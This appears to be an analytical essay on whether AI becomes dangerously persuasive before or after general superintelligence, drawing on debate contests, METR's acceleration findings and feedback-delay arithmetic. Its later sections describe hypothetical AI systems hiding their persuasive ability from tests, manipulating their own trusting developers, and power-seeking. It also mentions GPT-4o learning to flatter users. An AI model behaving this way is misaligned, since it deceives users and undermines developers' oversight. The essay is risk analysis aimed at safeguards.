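Altman's prediction has come true in a narrow sense. By May 2026, AI models that were not superintelligent could out-persuade world-champion debaters in short text conversations. But their lead depended on writing faster and at greater length. Linch, who takes a broader view of persuasion, rates current AI below the median professional.

Altman's emphasis has also changed. In October 2025 he said he worried more about accidental AI persuasion than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. OpenAI had seen an example of accidental persuasion that April, when users' ratings helped train GPT-4o to flatter people.

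Barnes had predicted something similar. She sketched pessimistic, central and optimistic versions of life five years later, in 2026. In the central version, developers train assistants on users' reactions, so the assistants learn to argue well for whatever the user already thinks and to present weak versions of the other side. In the pessimistic version, bots are very hard to tell from ordinary internet users, which is consistent with the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

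But it isn't clear that the companion and assistant she describes exist yet. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened attachment to it, though it isn't designed as a companion. Hardly any voters call AI their most credible source of election information.

Barnes was most wrong about general ability. In all three of Barnes's scenarios for 2026, AI assistants were useful but obviously limited. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic were informally estimating that AI helped them work about twelve times faster. Even if that is a large overestimate, general ability has grown much faster than Barnes pictured, which leaves less time for persuasion to get ahead of it.

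### Why persuasion might come later

The opposite prediction is that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and programming, where software can check its answers, long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion.

An AI should also find it harder to beat humans at persuasion than at mathematics, because humans evolved to persuade. Our ancestors gained allies and partners by persuading others, so natural selection had a very long time to improve this skill, whereas hardly anyone's survival depended on proving theorems.

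The same process should have made people hard to manipulate. Barnes accepts this and doubts that an untrusted stranger has many easy ways to control someone in a short conversation. She notes that MKUltra, a secret American programme to find methods of mind control, had little success, although she suspects it wasn't run very carefully. People also rarely change sides in politics. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

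The evolutionary argument is weaker for AI than for human strangers. People evolved to deal with others face to face, in small groups where a liar could lose his reputation, not with something that replies in under a second with 300 words of statistics or an assistant that has been right every day for a year. The contests with human experts also show that AI can beat the best available humans at one kind of persuasion, although it didn't evolve to persuade. But those contests left out voice, physical presence, group pressure and shared history, which cult leaders rely on, and humans may keep their advantage there for longer.

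Barnes also argued that persuasion is limited mostly by personal time. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than canvassers do, because people spend years with them. An AI could give that much time to everyone. If so, AI could become dangerously persuasive before it was more skilful at persuasion than humans, but only after people had spent a lot of time with it. Barnes expected that to take several years, and concluded that the danger would matter mainly if general AI progress was fairly slow.

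### Does progress spread to tasks that are hard to score?

Tadepalli uses persuasion to study whether rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers will spread to "fuzzy" tasks, where it's hard to say what counts as success. There is usually little evidence about this because nobody can score fuzzy tasks well. He thinks persuasion is a rare exception, since researchers can compare laboratory results with elections and propaganda campaigns. He finds impressive results in the laboratory but almost none outside it, and thinks we can use this to judge whether to expect progress in other fuzzy work, such as AI research.

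His comparison is useful, but persuasion is unusual among fuzzy tasks. One of the midterm chatbots' main difficulties was getting voters to reply. An AI that does research for its own developer doesn't have that problem, because the developer gives it data, computers and a manager who reads its reports. So AI could do well at research even if it continued to do badly at campaigning.

His argument is stronger when applied to persuasion itself. A model that gets better at programming won't necessarily get better at winning a suspicious person's trust. If it doesn't, someone has to train it to do that directly, which takes time.

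### Waiting for the results

Suppose an AI is learning to run political campaigns, and it takes three months to see whether a campaign worked. If it needs twelve rounds of learning, and each depends on the result of the one before, it will need:

12 × 3 months = 36 months

A faster computer doesn't shorten this. If human planners needed another month to think between rounds, they would take 48 months in total. An AI that thought ten times faster would still take about 37 months, and one that thought instantly would take 36.

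The delay depends heavily on what the persuader is trying to achieve. The delays below are only illustrative.

| What the AI is learning to do | Wait for each result | Twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Get a clerk to change bank details | 1 day | 12 days |
| Keep customers subscribed | 1 month | 1 year |
| Change how people vote | 3 months | 3 years |
| Win an executive's lasting trust | 1 year | 12 years |

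If waiting were the only obstacle, AI would master fraud long before political campaigning, and slow schemes against particular people last.

One way to shorten the wait is to run trials in parallel. Suppose each of the twelve rounds would settle one yes-or-no choice, such as whether to open with a question. A campaign could instead make all twelve choices at random for each voter and compare the results, which would settle all twelve in three months. With enough voters, this works well if the choices don't affect one another. If they do, there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, and many would have too few voters to give a clear answer.

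An AI could also use a faster measure of success, such as what people say immediately after a conversation. If eleven rounds took a week each and only a final round waited for the real result, the whole process would take about five and a half months. But the AI might learn the wrong lesson, because many changes of political opinion fade and people often rate flattery highly. If the final check failed, the AI would have to start again.

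A model could also need fewer rounds because of what it had learned elsewhere. One trained on decades of campaign research doesn't have to rediscover that facts persuade people. If this earlier learning replaced nine of the twelve rounds, the other three would take nine months.

These methods also work together, so calendar time is unlikely to hold back a well-funded persuader for decades. It's a much greater obstacle to an AI that has no access to people, or that must keep anyone from noticing a failed attempt.

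### Faster progress at Anthropic

Improving AI persuasion requires waiting for people, but general AI progress seems to be speeding up. METR, a non-profit, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

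Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR sees no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but isn't confident about this.

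Outsiders can't check all of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that software can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Persuading a suspicious person is a messy task, so the estimate isn't evidence that AI is becoming persuasive twice as fast.

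Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the study, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. Progress also depends on computing power, so she thinks software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. New ideas get harder to find, so she raises her estimate to roughly ten times the labour. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

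In Cotra's comparison, a researcher waiting three months for a campaign's results would have the equivalent of two and a half years to think about what they might be, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner. By her estimate, ten times the labour only doubles progress even when every experiment runs on a computer, which shows how much a bottleneck can matter.

Her equal-importance assumption gives a rough estimate for persuasion. If learning to persuade depended equally on labour and on feedback from people, and the amount of feedback stayed the same, ten times the labour would make learning about 3.2 times (√10) as fast. In the campaign example, where each round has to wait for the last, even unlimited labour would make learning only 1.3 times as fast. The true figure probably depends on how well a system can replace real feedback with reading and simulation.

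Faster general progress makes it less likely that dangerous persuasion will come first. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz says AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. A year allows only four rounds of learning from three-month campaigns. Naive extrapolations often fail, and both writers present theirs with caution. But even if progress stayed at twice its old rate, AI would advance as much in the three years the campaigner needed for twelve rounds as it previously would have in six.

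A superintelligence that had access to a chatbot company's logs, though, could begin with many of its lessons already learned.

### Three possible orders

The order may depend on the kind of harm. AI can already help fraudsters, and some people are already attached to chatbots, so those dangers have come before superintelligence. Reliably influencing particular powerful people requires long plans and learning from slow feedback, so that ability seems more likely to come with superintelligence or after it.

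| Order | Warning | Likely persuader | Safeguards worth building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion first | Perhaps years | A company, government or fraudster with a specialised AI | Persuasion tests, limits on training with users' reactions, disclosure of a chatbot's aims |
| Both together | Perhaps months | A general assistant that people already use | Faster tests, and limits on access that depend on general ability |
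| General intelligence first | Very little from persuasion tests | The AI itself, or whoever controls it | Isolation, approval by several people, outside checks, training a model not to manipulate |

If persuasion comes first, people should see growing fraud losses or striking experimental results while AI is still easy to control. Manipulation-specific safeguards would be most valuable then, because they work best against people who misuse weaker AI. But these warning signs might help less than they should, because a society full of skilful propaganda could become worse at recognising problems, including problems with AI. Barnes imagines companies using companion chatbots to turn the public against regulation by making people feel sorry for a companion that is "afraid" of being modified. Governments would therefore do better to regulate such products before most people depend on them. Barnes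 also recommends that developers avoid training models on simple customer feedback, which would be cheap to start now.

If dangerous persuasion and general superintelligence arrive together, the persuader would probably be a general model that nobody set out to make persuasive, which is the accidental persuasion Altman worries about. Tests would also go out of date quickly. The contests between AI and human experts took about seven months to run. If progress doubled in speed, models would improve as much in those seven months as they used to in fourteen. A company could deal with this by preparing its tests and recruiting participants before a model is finished, and by restricting access to any model that makes a large jump in general ability without waiting for its persuasion results.

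If general intelligence comes first, a persuasion test might show nothing unusual until very late, either because the system had never practised on people or because it was hiding its ability. The warning would have to come from measures of general ability, such as those METR studied. The system's first targets would probably be its own developers, who might have stopped checking its advice because it was so often right. Barnes thinks that once AI can plan strategically better than humans, people should worry mainly about power-seeking AI systems, which would use manipulation as only one of their tools. That makes general security more important than any rule about persuasion.

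Limits on access would be especially useful in this last case, because they would keep the superintelligence from practising on people. If its developer released it to hundreds of millions of users, it could complete twelve rounds of learning in less than two weeks for anything that shows results within a day.
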